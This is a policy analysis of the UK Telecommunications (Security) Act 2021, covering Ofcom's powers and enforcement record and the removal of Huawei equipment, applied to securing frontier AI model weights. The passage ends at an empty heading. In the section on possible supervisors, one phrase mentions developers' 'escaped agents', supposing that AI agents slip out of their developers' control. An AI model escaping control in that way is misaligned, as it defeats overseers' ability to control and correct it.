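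Much of the rest changes slowly, because two-person approval, access records and vetting do not depend on which model a company is running. The expensive measures take years to build. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) makes this point about secure data centres and protected supply chains, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes it about hardware supply chains and facilities. For these measures, a year spent on drafting matters less than giving companies early notice of what they will need.

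A code can also specify the outcome and let developers choose the method, as the EU code does by having developers name the attackers they intend to stop. RAND's levels fit this approach because each one describes an attacker. The code could require SL3 for any frontier model and SL4 for any that passed a published test of dangerous ability. A developer whose new model passed the test would then have to meet the stricter level at once, with no change to the code's wording. Someone other than the developer would have to decide whether a model had passed. The SL5 draft lets each company set the threshold for its own models, so a company could postpone the cost of stricter protection.

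Outcomes are hard to check. "Able to stop a criminal syndicate" is nearly as vague as "appropriate and proportionate", and the absence of a known theft does not show that a developer has met the standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025, but national security experts told RAND that the great majority of major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

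The code could require an outcome that testers can check, for example that a skilled team with an ordinary employee's credentials cannot remove more than 1% of the weights within a set period. RAND's SL3 already includes expert testers with staff credentials and access to the system's design. Such a test would stay relevant when the developer changed its software, and the testers could update their techniques without waiting for Parliament. It would give weaker assurance against states, whose methods may be years ahead of those of commercial testers. The code would therefore still need to name some specific measures for SL4, such as physically separate storage, and the NCSC would have to help choose the tests.

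## Ofcom's powers and how it has used them

Section 105M of the *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021* requires Ofcom to "seek to ensure" that telecoms providers comply with their security duties. Ofcom must make a real effort, but a provider's breach does not automatically put Ofcom in breach too. Ofcom decides how strictly to enforce the duties, and must publish a policy explaining how it uses its powers.

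### Questions, tests and inspections

Ofcom supervises mostly by requesting information. Under section 135 of the Communications Act 2003, it can send a company an information notice, which the company must answer. The 2021 Act widened this power, so Ofcom can now make a provider produce information that does not yet exist, keep records it would otherwise delete, or analyse its own data and hand over the results. The notice must give Ofcom's reasons.

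Under section 105N, Ofcom can assess a provider's compliance or appoint someone else to do it. The provider must cooperate and pay the costs Ofcom reasonably incurs, so the expense need not stop Ofcom from examining a large network.

To see things for itself, Ofcom can issue an assessment notice under section 105O. The notice can require a provider to:

- run specified tests, or let someone else run them
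- make staff available for interview
- let inspectors enter its premises and watch work in progress
- show inspectors equipment and documents, copy them and explain them

The tests can cover buildings and people as well as machines, so Ofcom could presumably order a provider to send its own staff fake phishing emails. A test that risks real damage must use techniques an attacker might use. Staff can refuse to be interviewed. Inspectors cannot enter homes or demand legally privileged documents, and Ofcom must publish how many times they enter premises each year.

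A provider can delay an inspection by appealing. An assessment notice normally takes effect only when the time for an appeal has run out, and an appeal suspends it until the tribunal decides. Ofcom can shorten this delay in urgent cases, but it must still give at least 14 days' notice. If the provider appeals within those 14 days, it has to run the tests and offer the interviews the notice requires, but it need not admit inspectors or hand over material until the appeal ends.

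Two weeks' notice of an inspection does little harm when the inspector wants to see how a network is built, because the provider cannot rebuild it in that time. Notice would do more harm at an AI developer, where the evidence might be a list of who can read the model weights, which an administrator could edit within hours. An AI law would need either unannounced inspections or access records that the developer cannot alter.

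Ofcom also runs a testing scheme called TBEST with the NCSC and the government. According to Ofcom's *Our network security and network resilience work* (2023), testers use intelligence about real threats to imitate an attack by a state or a large criminal group, and record how well the provider detects, contains and responds to it. Ofcom runs the scheme in cooperation with the industry but can order a similar test if necessary. This part of Ofcom's work would suit AI developers best because it measures whether defences work against the attackers who matter most.

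### Fines, urgent orders and lawsuits

If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to believe that a provider has broken a security duty, it notifies the provider, considers its response and then decides whether there was a breach and what penalty to impose.

| Breach | Maximum fine | Maximum for each day the breach continues |
|---|---|---|
| Most security duties | 10% of relevant turnover | £100,000 |
| Failing to explain a departure from the Code of Practice | £10 million | £50,000 |

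The Secretary of State can change the fixed sums if both Houses of Parliament approve.

Ofcom can fine a provider up to £10 million for refusing to explain itself. This is lower than the maximum fine for breaching its duties only if the provider's turnover is above £100 million. A provider with a turnover of £1 billion could face a fine of up to £100 million for a breach, while one with a turnover of £60 million could face at most £6 million. Ofcom has to keep any fine proportionate, so the higher cap on smaller providers' fines for refusal may never matter in practice.

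The turnover cap would work badly for AI developers. A laboratory with investors but no customers has no turnover, so a cap of ten per cent of turnover would be zero and the laboratory would face only the daily penalty. A company that has raised billions could treat £100,000 a day, or £36.5 million a year, as a cost of doing business. An AI law would need a large fixed sum as an alternative maximum.

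Sections 105U and 105V let Ofcom order a provider to take interim steps before it completes a full investigation, which can take a year or more. Ofcom must have reasonable grounds to believe that the provider is breaching, or has breached, its duties to guard against or respond to compromises, and that the breach has caused a compromise or created an imminent risk of one. The compromise must also be serious enough to justify the order. Ofcom must first give the provider a chance to respond, but it decides how long to allow. If the provider disobeys the order, Ofcom can ask a court for an injunction. Ofcom must also start and finish the full case as soon as reasonably practicable, so it cannot use an interim order as a substitute for proving a breach.

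A regulator of AI developers would probably value this power more than the power to fine. If inspectors found that hundreds of contractors could read a model's weights, they could order the developer to cut off that access within days, though the order would have to come before anyone stole the weights.

Under section 105W, a provider owes its main security duties to everyone whom a breach may affect, and anyone who suffers loss from a breach can sue for compensation. Ofcom must consent to the lawsuit, and the provider has a defence if it took all reasonable steps and exercised all due diligence. People can also sue someone who deliberately induced the breach. A similar rule for AI would let a hospital sue a developer if attackers used the developer's stolen model to help shut the hospital down. But the hospital would struggle to prove which model the attackers used and how much difference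 it made, so the threat of a lawsuit would probably add little to the threat of a fine.

Providers can appeal to a tribunal against Ofcom's decisions. For most security decisions, the tribunal must apply the principles of judicial review "without taking any special account of the merits of the case". It asks whether Ofcom followed the law, acted fairly and reached a rational decision, not whether the tribunal itself would have decided the same way. This rule covers assessment notices, interim steps and demands for explanations. The Act's list of decisions under the rule leaves out section 105S, which Ofcom uses to impose fines, so the tribunal may be able to review fines more fully. This seems sensible, because a tribunal is badly placed to second-guess an urgent technical order, and a company facing a very large fine has a stronger claim to a full hearing.

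### What the security reports say

Ofcom must report to the Secretary of State on the sector's security, first after two years and then annually. The first report covered October 2022 to October 2024. Ofcom described the overall signs as "broadly positive" and made no specific policy recommendations. Providers were at an early stage of their security programmes, and some smaller ones said they were struggling with the cost.

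The second report covers October 2024 to September 2025. Ofcom had sent the 38 providers in Tiers 1 and 2 two rounds of questions about the Code and assessed their answers on 67 of its 258 measures. A third round, on about 64 more, was under way. Three years after the duties took effect, Ofcom had checked about a quarter of the measures and asked providers about roughly half. Much of that delay comes from the Code, whose original deadlines ran from 2024 to 2028.

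Ofcom found that providers were keeping better track of outdated equipment and handling incidents more methodically. About half of the seven Tier 1 providers regularly tested whether they could restore their systems from backups. Ofcom also found three areas of difficulty.

| Problem | Tier 1 providers | Tier 2 providers |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly not applying supply-chain measures when the supplier is another provider | Just under 50% | 10% |
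| Finding it uneconomic or impractical to test equipment properly before signing a contract | Over 50% | 25% |
| Likely to miss deadlines for controlling who can log in to what | About 50% | 10% |

The largest companies did worse on all three. Their networks are older and more complicated, and Ofcom said that some would miss the login deadlines because they were building larger, long-term systems. Their weaker results are still awkward for a regime that gives the largest providers the earliest deadlines. Ofcom did not think any of these problems serious enough for a formal investigation.

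Providers reported 625 incidents during the year, down from 1,526 the year before. Ofcom attributed much of the fall to the replacement of old copper phone lines, and some of it to changes in how companies classify incidents. So the drop is poor evidence that networks became more secure.

Only nine of the 625 were cyber incidents, compared with eight the year before, and four of the nine probably fell below the threshold for compulsory reporting. Ofcom was not sure that these low numbers reflected how many incidents had really occurred, and said it would investigate. It had good reason for doubt, because in the same year it named Salt Typhoon, the Chinese hacking campaign, as the main threat to UK telecoms and found that some major providers needed to improve how they search their networks for intruders. The low numbers could mean that attacks rarely succeed, that providers fail to notice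 them, or that providers notice them but decide the law does not require a report.

Ofcom's account of the year mentions no assessment notice and no entry to a provider's premises. Ofcom had relied on written answers from the companies. One provider's answers were so poor that Ofcom met its managers and sent a warning letter. Ofcom planned to make more use of inspections and targeted tests in 2026.

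The government published the second report in March 2026 with parts blacked out. The redactions follow the passages on all three problem areas and on Salt Typhoon, and they hide one of Ofcom's plans for the next year. The published version does not name any provider as struggling. Under the Act, the Secretary of State must consider leaving out anything that would seriously harm a particular company, and a list of weak networks would also help attackers. But customers cannot tell whether their own phone company is one of those falling behind. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so even a percentage could identify one, and the public version of an equivalent report might contain very little.

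In its summary of the second report, the government said that the framework "is proving effective" and that Ofcom had no specific policy recommendations. That judgement rests mainly on the measures providers say they have adopted. Ofcom has no good way to count the attacks those measures prevented.

### Investigations and fines

| Company | Subject | Legal basis | Outcome or opening date |
|---|---|---|---|
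| BT | Failure of 999 call handling, June 2023 | Section 105A and the regulations | Breach found; £17.5 million fine |
| Vonage | Interrupted access to emergency services | Opened partly under the Act, decided under older telecoms rules | £700,000 fine |
| Three | UK-wide loss of voice calls, June 2025 | Sections 105A and 105C | Opened December 2025 |
| BT | Calls between EE and other networks, July 2025 | Sections 105A and 105C | Opened December 2025 |
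| Zayo and Tata Communications | Answers to information notices | Section 135 | Opened August 2026 |
| Daisy Communications | Missing written risk assessments | Section 105A and the regulations | Opened November 2026 |

Ofcom appears to have found a breach of the new security duties only once, in the 999 case. BT's call-handling service failed on 25 June 2023, and nearly 14,000 attempts to reach the emergency services did not connect. Ofcom concluded that BT had not prepared properly for such a failure and fined it £17.5 million in July 2024. The fine was less than 0.1% of the BT group's annual revenue of about £20 billion, and a tiny fraction of the legal maximum.

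In the Vonage case, Ofcom first considered the security duties but then focused on a General Condition, one of the ordinary rules for telecoms companies, because the most serious concerns were about emergency calls. It fined Gigaclear £122,500 under these older rules for failing to give the emergency services accurate caller locations. Ofcom therefore did not use its enforcement powers under the Act in the year to September 2025.

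Ofcom opened the two outage investigations soon after. *Investigation into Three following voice service outage on 25 June 2025* (2025) concerns a failure that stopped customers across the UK from making calls, including emergency calls. *Investigation into BT following voice service interconnect outages* (2025) concerns a software fault that cut off calls between EE and other networks for two days in July 2025. Both investigations were still open in summer 2026.

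Ofcom has also begun to act against companies it suspects of answering its questions badly. In June 2025 it sent Zayo and Tata Communications notices asking how they were meeting their security duties. In August 2026 it announced an investigation into each company (Ofcom, *Investigation into Zayo Group UK Limited*, 2026; Ofcom, *Investigation into Tata Communications (UK) Limited*, 2026). It suspects that Zayo answered late and that its answers may have been incomplete or inaccurate. The cases matter because the system relies on written answers, but almost 14 months passed between the notices and the investigations.

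The Daisy case came out of a wider check on risk assessments. Ofcom reported in an open letter that almost all providers had identified some security risks, but many had spread the information across several documents, which made it hard to see what they had assessed, and some had paid too little attention to new threats and suppliers. In June 2026 Ofcom asked Daisy for the yearly assessments it should have written in 2024 and 2025, and Daisy could not produce either. Jackson noted that Daisy had merged with the business arm of Virgin Media O2 but did not think this excused the lapse. Ofcom opened the investigation on 27 November 2026 and has not concluded that Daisy broke the law.

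When Ofcom asked for the assessments, the first missing one was about a year and a half overdue. A regulator overseeing only a few AI developers could ask for such assessments every year.

Ofcom's published cases are all about outages, emergency calls or paperwork. None is about a foreign intelligence service breaking into a network, although that threat was one of the main reasons for the Act. Ofcom may handle such cases privately with the NCSC, which may be wise. Outsiders therefore have very little evidence on whether the regime has hindered state attackers, which is the question that matters most for AI.

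### The statutory review

Section 14 of the Act requires the Secretary of State to review how well the duties and Ofcom's powers are working, and to publish the first report within five years of the Act's passing, by 16 November 2026.

In July 2026 the government broke up DSIT and shared its work among other departments. An enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport took over responsibility for telecoms, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. A month later, the government's *Call for evidence on the impact and effectiveness* (2026) invited views on the Act, the regulations and the Code from anyone who had dealt with them. Digital Policy Alert, a website that tracks technology policy, gives the closing date as 12 October.

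Officials had five weeks between that date and the legal deadline to analyse the responses and write a report. The government does not appear to have published one by the deadline or in the weeks after it. Section 14 sets no penalty for lateness. Anyone who wants to copy the Act for AI therefore has no official evaluation to use yet, and should probably wait for it before settling the details, since it is the best chance to learn from providers what the duties changed and what they cost.

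### Who could supervise AI developers

A supervisor would need legal power to access a developer's systems. Its staff would need to understand what they find there and hold security clearances to receive intelligence about foreign attackers. The supervisor would also need enough independence to punish a company that ministers want to please.

| Candidate | Legal powers | Technical staff | Clearances | Independence |
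|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Strong, but over telecoms | Know networks; few AI specialists | Already works with the NCSC on state attacks | Independent of ministers |
| AI Security Institute | None | Know frontier models best | Government staff, whom the state can vet | Reports to the centre of government |
| NCSC | None to enforce | Know state attackers best | Highest, as part of GCHQ | Part of an intelligence agency |
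| New regulator | Whatever Parliament grants | Would have to recruit them | Would take time to arrange | Parliament could write it into the law |

Ofcom would be the quickest choice of regulator for AI developers. It has run this kind of regime for four years, has procedures for notices, fines and appeals, and already enforces rules against internet companies. On 30 November 2026 it fined four pornography providers a total of £875,000, partly for ignoring its information requests. It has begun to consider frontier AI, but only as a danger to phone networks. In April 2026 it asked telecoms providers to assess the risks from new models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to ISPreview's *Ofcom Asks UK Telecoms Providers to Assess Security Risks of Frontier AI* (2026).

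Ofcom's main weakness as an AI security regulator is its lack of AI expertise. Its engineers know how a phone network fails, but a model's weights need a different kind of protection, and Ofcom would compete for specialists with the companies it regulated. Its telecoms record also suggests a cautious regulator that prefers discussion to inspection. That approach may suit AI less well than telecoms, where equipment changes slowly, because an AI company can build and release a new model while an investigation is still in its first stage.

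The AI Security Institute has the specialists. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and later renamed it, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the October 2026 budget gave it another £120 million. But it has no statutory right to see a model, so developers give it access voluntarily.

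The institute has also moved closer to ministers, joining the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet when the government broke up DSIT. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* describes a taskforce in the same office that directs the government's AI strategy, including the use of AI to boost growth. An enforcement team there might have to fine a company while colleagues were asking it to build a data centre in Britain. Even if the team behaved impeccably, the company's rivals would find that hard to believe.

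The NCSC understands the attackers. In the year covered by its latest review, it received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, 80 of them nationally significant, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. It is also about to launch a scheme that vouches for companies that simulate attacks, which a supervisor could use to choose testers. Yet it would be a poor enforcer. It is part of GCHQ, and an American developer would be reluctant to show a foreign intelligence agency exactly where its defences are weak. British companies that now call the NCSC after a breach might also hesitate to do so if it could fine AI developers, because they would wonder whether it could fine them too.

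A new regulator has support in Parliament. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed ten gaps in the UK's protection against dangerous AI, including the lack of any statutory power to access models. The Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises the committee's proposals, which include a bill in the next session of Parliament and a regulator separate from the institute. The regulator could demand independent checks on developers' safety claims, pause risky training, block a release or suspend a service. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and the institute would supply the technical evidence.

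The committee was thinking mainly about unsafe models, so its proposals do not deal directly with foreign states stealing safe ones. The same regulator could still do both jobs, because both require access to a developer's systems and both include dealing with the developer's own escaped agents. Setting up the regulator would take time, because Parliament has to pass a law and the new body then has to find staff and get them vetted. A regulator that covered only the security of a few developers would be very small, and losing three or four people could leave it unable to function.

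### Cooperation and enforcement in one body

The government still relies on persuasion. In late 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be open about risks and offered them independent evaluation by the AI Security Institute, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute's position as delicate as calls for regulation grow.

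Voluntary access has advantages. A developer that trusts the institute may show it an unfinished model, admit that a test went badly or ask for help with a strange result. If the institute could fine developers, they would involve lawyers in those conversations and be less open. Inspection powers cannot make people volunteer information that an inspector has not thought to ask for.

Ofcom's record suggests that this worry is justified. The Vonage case and both outage investigations that Ofcom opened in December 2025 began after the company reported the incident itself. A phone company has little choice about reporting, because its customers notice when their calls fail. An AI developer could stay silent about a theft of its weights that nobody outside had noticed, and it would have more reason to if reporting might lead to an investigation. Companies may already be withholding some cyber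 reports from Ofcom, which received nine in a year, but the number alone isn't enough to tell. A law for AI developers should reduce or waive the penalty for a company that reports a compromise promptly and fully, and impose a heavy one on a company that hides it.

The opposite risk is that developers cooperate only while it doesn't hurt their interests. A company can stop giving the institute access when a result threatens a launch, and it can choose what to show. According to the Society for Computers and Law, developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but companies set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. Former employees also described contracts and financial pressures that discourage staff from speaking up. The telecoms inspection powers would do little about that, since staff can refuse to speak to inspectors.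 To be willing, they would have to know that they wouldn't lose their jobs or shares for speaking.

The telecoms regime handles the tension between advising companies and enforcing rules against them by leaving advice to the NCSC and enforcement to Ofcom. For AI, the NCSC and the AI Security Institute could give confidential advice, help to write the code and train the testers, while a separate regulator issued notices, sent in inspectors and imposed fines.

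Separating the institute from the regulator creates a problem that matters more for AI than for telecoms. The institute might learn from a voluntary test that a developer's weights were badly exposed, while the regulator knew nothing about it. If the institute always passed on what it learned, developers would tell it less. If it never did, the state could know that a theft was likely and do nothing. Drafters could reuse the section 105L test, so that the institute would have to report a serious threat to public safety, public health or national security to the regulator but would keep ordinary findings to itself. However, developers would know the rule in advance, and those with the worst security, which the regulator most needs to hear about, might avoid voluntary tests.

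A regulator separate from the institute seems right, and if Parliament creates the body the committee wants, security should be part of its job from the start. If that bill stalls, Parliament could give the task to a dedicated unit inside Ofcom, with staff on loan from the NCSC and the institute. The unit could start sooner because Ofcom already has lawyers, procedures and a reputation for independence, and Parliament could move it to a new regulator later. Either body should have inspection powers that an appeal does not suspend, and should begin testing developers' defences in its first year.

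## Designated vendor directions and the removal of Huawei equipment

Ofcom enforces rules about how a telecoms provider runs its network, but ministers decide which suppliers the provider may use. The *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021* gave them this power by adding sections 105Z1 to 105Z27 to the Communications Act 2003. Huawei appears to be the only supplier against which they have publicly used it.

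### How the power works

A designation notice under section 105Z8 names the supplier but does not restrict its customers. The Secretary of State imposes restrictions by giving particular telecoms providers a designated vendor direction under section 105Z1. The direction can cover the supplier's services as well as its equipment.

The direction binds the operators that receive it, so Huawei can still lawfully offer 5G equipment in Britain, but those operators cannot lawfully install it. This approach works well for restricting a supplier controlled from abroad, because the operators' networks and revenue are in Britain, where ministers can enforce an order. However, an operator that has not received a direction can keep buying Huawei equipment.

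Section 105Z8 lists matters that the Secretary of State may consider before naming a supplier:

- the quality, reliability and security of its products, including how it develops, makes and maintains them
- how widely customers use the products in the UK and abroad
- who develops the products, and who owns or controls the supplier
- which countries those people and companies are based in or connected to, and how their conduct affects any country's national security
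- how easily someone could influence them, or require them, to act against national security

The list is not exhaustive, and no item on it requires proof of wrongdoing. Ministers could designate a supplier with a clean record because its home government can give it orders.

The Secretary of State must consider both the notice and the direction necessary in the interests of national security, and a direction's requirements must be proportionate to their aim. A direction can apply to only certain parts of a network. It can also cover equipment that a provider bought lawfully before the Act existed, and these sections include no compensation for the provider. The Secretary of State must consider any deadline reasonable.

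Before issuing a direction, the Secretary of State must consult the supplier and the affected providers where this is reasonably practicable. The Secretary of State must also give reasons, send the supplier a copy of the direction, and lay the direction and the designation notice before Parliament, which does not vote on them. Ministers can skip any of these steps if they think it would harm national security. They can also forbid the companies to disclose what a direction contains, or even that a consultation or a fine exists. A company is responsible if an employee leaks the information, unless it took all reasonable steps to prevent the leak.

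| Breach | Maximum fine | Maximum for each further day |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeying a direction | 10% of the provider's turnover from telecoms | £100,000 |
| Failing to provide a compliance plan that ministers have demanded | £10 million | £50,000 |
| Refusing or obstructing an Ofcom inspection | £10 million | £50,000 |
| Breaking a secrecy requirement | £10 million | £50,000 |

Ofcom enforces the inspection duty, and the Secretary of State enforces the other three. Ofcom can inspect a provider only if the Secretary of State has told it to monitor that provider. Ofcom must give the provider at least 28 days' notice. Providers can appeal an assessment notice to the tribunal, but not an inspection notice.

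In an urgent case the Secretary of State can order a provider to act before reaching a final decision on whether it broke a direction. This requires reasonable grounds to believe that the provider broke the direction, and that the breach caused, or created an immediate risk of, a serious threat to national security or significant harm to the security of a network. The provider must obey at once. The Secretary of State must then confirm or withdraw the order as soon as reasonably practicable, and must hear the provider before confirming it.

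The minister who names a supplier also writes the order, decides whether providers have obeyed it and sets the fines. This is convenient when the evidence is secret intelligence. But the minister may also want faster broadband and good relations with the operators, and so have reason to overlook a missed deadline.

### The evaluation centre and the decisions of 2020

For years the UK managed the risk from Huawei by inspecting its products at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, which opened in Oxfordshire in 2010. Huawei paid for the centre, and from 2014 a board that included government officials oversaw its work and reported on it every year.

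The reports for 2018 to 2021 all raised serious concerns about Huawei's engineering. The UK government's *Designation Notice under section 105Z8 of the Communications Act 2003* quotes the 2020 report's statement that the NCSC had seen "significant issues in Huawei's product quality over a number of years". The board found no overall improvement during 2020. Carelessly written software is dangerous whoever wrote it, because any attacker can exploit the mistakes. In its published reasons, the government does not claim that the centre ever found a backdoor.

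In January 2020 the government allowed Huawei equipment to stay in UK networks, within limits. It told operators to remove the equipment from the core of their networks and to reduce it to 35% of their 5G and full-fibre access networks, both within three years.

Four months later the United States tightened its sanctions. The new rule, which it extended in August, stopped Huawei from buying or making chips that depended on certain American technology without a US government licence. The default was to refuse these licences. Huawei would have to redesign its products around other components and tools. The centre had spent years studying the old versions, and the UK government thought that checking the new ones might be impossible.

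On 14 July 2020 the Digital Secretary, Oliver Dowden, told the Commons that operators must buy no new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and must remove what they had by 2027. He said he had listened to MPs who wanted Huawei out of 5G altogether (Hansard, *UK Telecommunications*, 2020). In a later answer, republished by Parallel Parliament, a minister said that an earlier deadline would have added considerable cost and delay and increased the risk of disruption to mobile networks.

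### The notice and direction of October 2022

After the Act gave them binding powers, ministers consulted Huawei and 35 providers from 18 February to 21 March 2022. They received 26 responses, some from providers with no comments. Most providers accepted the security case but argued about definitions and dates. Michelle Donelan, then the Digital Secretary, signed the notice and the direction on 12 October, and the direction took effect two days later.

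The UK government gave the designated vendor direction on Huawei to 35 providers, including some that used no Huawei equipment. In the government's *Proposals to issue a designation notice and designated vendor direction for Huawei* (2022), ministers reasoned that the providers without Huawei equipment were large enough, or important enough in their regions, to endanger national security if they started using it. The recipients included BT, Vodafone, Tesco Mobile, and the British operations of China Telecom and China Mobile.

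The UK government's *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003* contains 12 requirements. The table compares its main deadlines with those in the original advice, as listed in a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, and those in the ministers' consultation draft.

| Requirement | Advice of 2020 | Draft of February 2022 | Legal deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
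| Install no more Huawei equipment in 5G networks, except to maintain what is there | September 2021 | Immediately | 14 October 2022 |
| Remove Huawei from mobile networks serving sites important to national security | Not listed | 28 January 2023 | 28 January 2023 |
| Reduce Huawei to 35% of 5G access networks | January 2023 | 31 July 2023 | 31 July 2023 |
| Reduce Huawei to 35% of full-fibre access networks | January 2023 | 31 July 2023 | 31 October 2023 |
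| Remove Huawei from the core of all networks | January 2023 | 28 January 2023 | 31 December 2023 |
| Remove Huawei's high-capacity transmission equipment from the core | Not listed | 31 December 2025 | 31 December 2025 |
| Remove Huawei from 5G networks entirely | 2027 | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2027 |

The deadline for removing Huawei equipment from the network core moved the furthest, by 11 months. Operators blamed the pandemic and supply shortages, and some warned that rushing the work would seriously disrupt service for millions of customers. Ministers accepted that the delay left the UK exposed for longer, and in return required two progress reports during 2023. They also narrowed the transmission requirement from whole networks to the core.

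The government calculates the 35% limit for 5G in several ways, so that an operator cannot meet it while still depending heavily on Huawei. For example, if an operator had 5G on 6,000 large masts and 1,000 small transmitters, a single limit across all 7,000 sites would allow 2,450 Huawei sites. If these were all large masts, Huawei would supply about 41% of the masts, which carry most of the traffic. The direction instead applies the limit to each type of site, which allows Huawei equipment at 2,100 large masts and 350 small transmitters. A separate 35% limit on traffic stops the operator from concentrating Huawei equipment at its busiest sites.

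Ministers changed the fibre calculation after the consultation. The draft counted the exchange devices that connect fibre lines, but these vary in size, so the final version counts their ports. Ministers refused a request to include lines that an operator had promised but not yet built. Counting those lines could have let an operator keep its working network above the 35% limit indefinitely.

The remaining requirements cover equipment that providers may keep. Huawei's staff may log in remotely only from within the UK, except for specialist maintenance that nobody else can provide. The provider's own employees must watch these sessions in real time. When Huawei's engineers visit a site, someone qualified to spot a security risk must accompany them. Providers must also have the equipment's risks evaluated, which in 2022 meant using the evaluation centre.

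### Missed deadlines and progress

BT met the 5G limit on time for both traffic and sites, according to Silicon UK, but missed the core deadline at the end of 2023. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that BT had moved 30 million customers and that other suppliers' equipment carried over 99% of its core traffic, including all 4G and 5G data and calls. The rest was on its old 2G and 3G networks. Howard Watson, BT's chief security and networks officer, later told Data Center Dynamics that the remaining equipment managed customers' data bundles and carried no traffic, and that BT expected to remove it by the end of the following month.

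This breach involved little traffic, but it mattered more for security because the government treats the core as the most sensitive part of a network. ISPreview's *BT Miss Deadline to Remove All Huawei Kit from UK Core Network* (2024) suggested that several other operators might have missed the deadline too.

The £100,000 daily fine applies only after the Secretary of State has formally confirmed a breach and the provider has failed to put it right as instructed, contrary to press reports that BT risked the fine for every day it was late. The breach itself can bring a fine of up to 10% of turnover, but Chris Bryant, then the telecoms minister, told a Commons committee on 19 March 2025 that no rules yet existed for calculating turnover in these cases. Ministers had given providers their orders in October 2022 without settling how to calculate the main penalty for disobeying them.

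The committee took five minutes to approve an order correcting this, as Hansard's *Draft Electronic Communications (Networks and Services) (Designated Vendor Directions) (Penalties) Order 2025* (2025) records. The order became law on 2 April 2025, 15 months after BT missed its deadline. Any turnover-based fine during those 15 months would probably have faced a legal challenge. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Fourteenth Report on the Secretary of State's functions* (2026) said the order removed "any ambiguity" from the original wording.

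At the same hearing, the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer asked whether BT would be fined, how each of the 35 providers was progressing, and what ministers thought of other suppliers and of the Chinese AI model DeepSeek. Bryant declined to discuss individual cases or security matters and said only that the government believed the industry was "on track" for 2027.

Ofcom cannot supply the missing information, because its reports on providers' progress go to the Secretary of State under the UK government's *Monitoring direction under s.105Z12 of the Communications Act 2003*. In March 2026 a requester asked Ofcom for a list of any breaches by EE, Vodafone, O2 and Three. Ofcom replied in *Freedom of Information request* (2026) that it held no such list, that DSIT would hold one, and that national security exceptions might apply to future requests.

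The government does not appear to have announced any fine under these powers. Ministers can cite national security to forbid a provider from disclosing a fine, so the public record would look the same whether they had fined providers in secret or let every missed deadline pass.

Two deadlines remained in October 2024, according to Bryant's answer to a written question (Parallel Parliament, *Huawei*, 2024). The first, for transmission equipment in the core, passed at the end of 2025, and the government does not appear to have published whether providers met it. The second, for the complete removal of Huawei from 5G, is 31 December 2027, about a year away. After missing the core deadline, BT said its work on masts was on target, according to TechRadar's *BT reportedly misses deadline to ditch Huawei kit*. In January 2026, however, *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* (Tarre,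 2026) reported that the replacement work had taken longer than the industry expected. As of late 2026, there is no published figure for how much Huawei equipment is left, and the official view that removal is on schedule rests on a statement from March 2025.

### Costs and delays

In July 2020 the government expected its decisions on Huawei to cost up to £2 billion, a figure also given in The Verge's *UK bans Huawei from 5G networks, with total removal by 2027*. Dowden told MPs that the decisions would together delay the 5G rollout by two to three years. BT estimated that the July ban would cost it no more than the £500 million it had already set aside for the January limit, according to TelecomLead's *Strand Consult views on Huawei's equipment removal by BT and Vodafone*.

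The timetable probably explains why BT expected removing all the equipment to cost no more than removing part of it. Operators replace radio equipment every few years anyway, so with seven years' notice they could do much of the work during normal upgrades. BT's estimate therefore gives some support to the government's refusal to set an earlier date.

The removal work still went beyond 5G. BT told MPs, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, that Huawei supplied about two-thirds of its 4G radio network. Most of BT's early 5G equipment also came from Huawei, because it had to work with the 4G equipment already on the masts. Vodafone said Huawei supplied roughly a third of its radio network. An operator that removes Huawei from 5G may therefore have to replace older equipment on the same mast, and the direction's definition of a 5G network can include that equipment.

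Vodafone told its customers that the ban would delay 5G in areas that did not have it yet. Ben Poskaitis, a connectivity specialist at NetCov, blamed the replacement work for London's 5G falling behind other British cities. This is plausible, since crews replacing old masts have less time to build new ones, but planning rules and crowded sites could also have slowed London down. Nobody appears to have published the total cost of removal, so there is no way to check the 2020 estimates.

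Removing a major supplier also made the UK more dependent on the others. In a written statement to Parliament on its plan to attract new suppliers, the government acknowledged this risk and committed up to £250 million to begin reducing it. The shortage of suppliers also shaped the direction. When respondents suggested applying the 35% limit to every vendor, ministers replied that this would make networks less resilient because there were too few alternatives.

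### Huawei's objections

Huawei told the government in 2022 that it was not a security risk and that ministers had no grounds to designate it. It denied that the Chinese state could compel it to act against the UK. Ministers pointed to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 and to the way the Chinese state uses its laws. They argued that the state could order Huawei's employees to act without the company's knowledge.

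Huawei's record in Britain does little to settle that dispute. Telecoms Tech News noted in 2020 that British operators had used its equipment for decades "without issue", while Sir Richard Dearlove, a former head of MI6, called the company an "intimate part of the Chinese state". The absence of known incidents is weak evidence, because successful spying may go unnoticed and the government was worried about what China might order in a future crisis. But ministers can use the same argument against any Chinese supplier, and no supplier can refute it through good conduct.

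Huawei had a stronger argument about product quality. It said that the government could not show Huawei's products were any worse than its competitors', and that they received more scrutiny. No other supplier had a centre devoted to finding its mistakes, so the reports show that Huawei's engineering was poor but not that Ericsson's or Nokia's was better. The government answered that Huawei's combined risks, including its links to China and its large market share, significantly exceeded those of other vendors, but its published response does not compare the products themselves.

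Huawei also argued that any risks were common to all suppliers and called for industry-wide rules. The Act's security duties are such rules, but ministers did not think they were enough. If the concern is that a government could give a supplier secret orders, treating all suppliers alike would mean ignoring the main difference between them.

### Was it American policy or British evidence?

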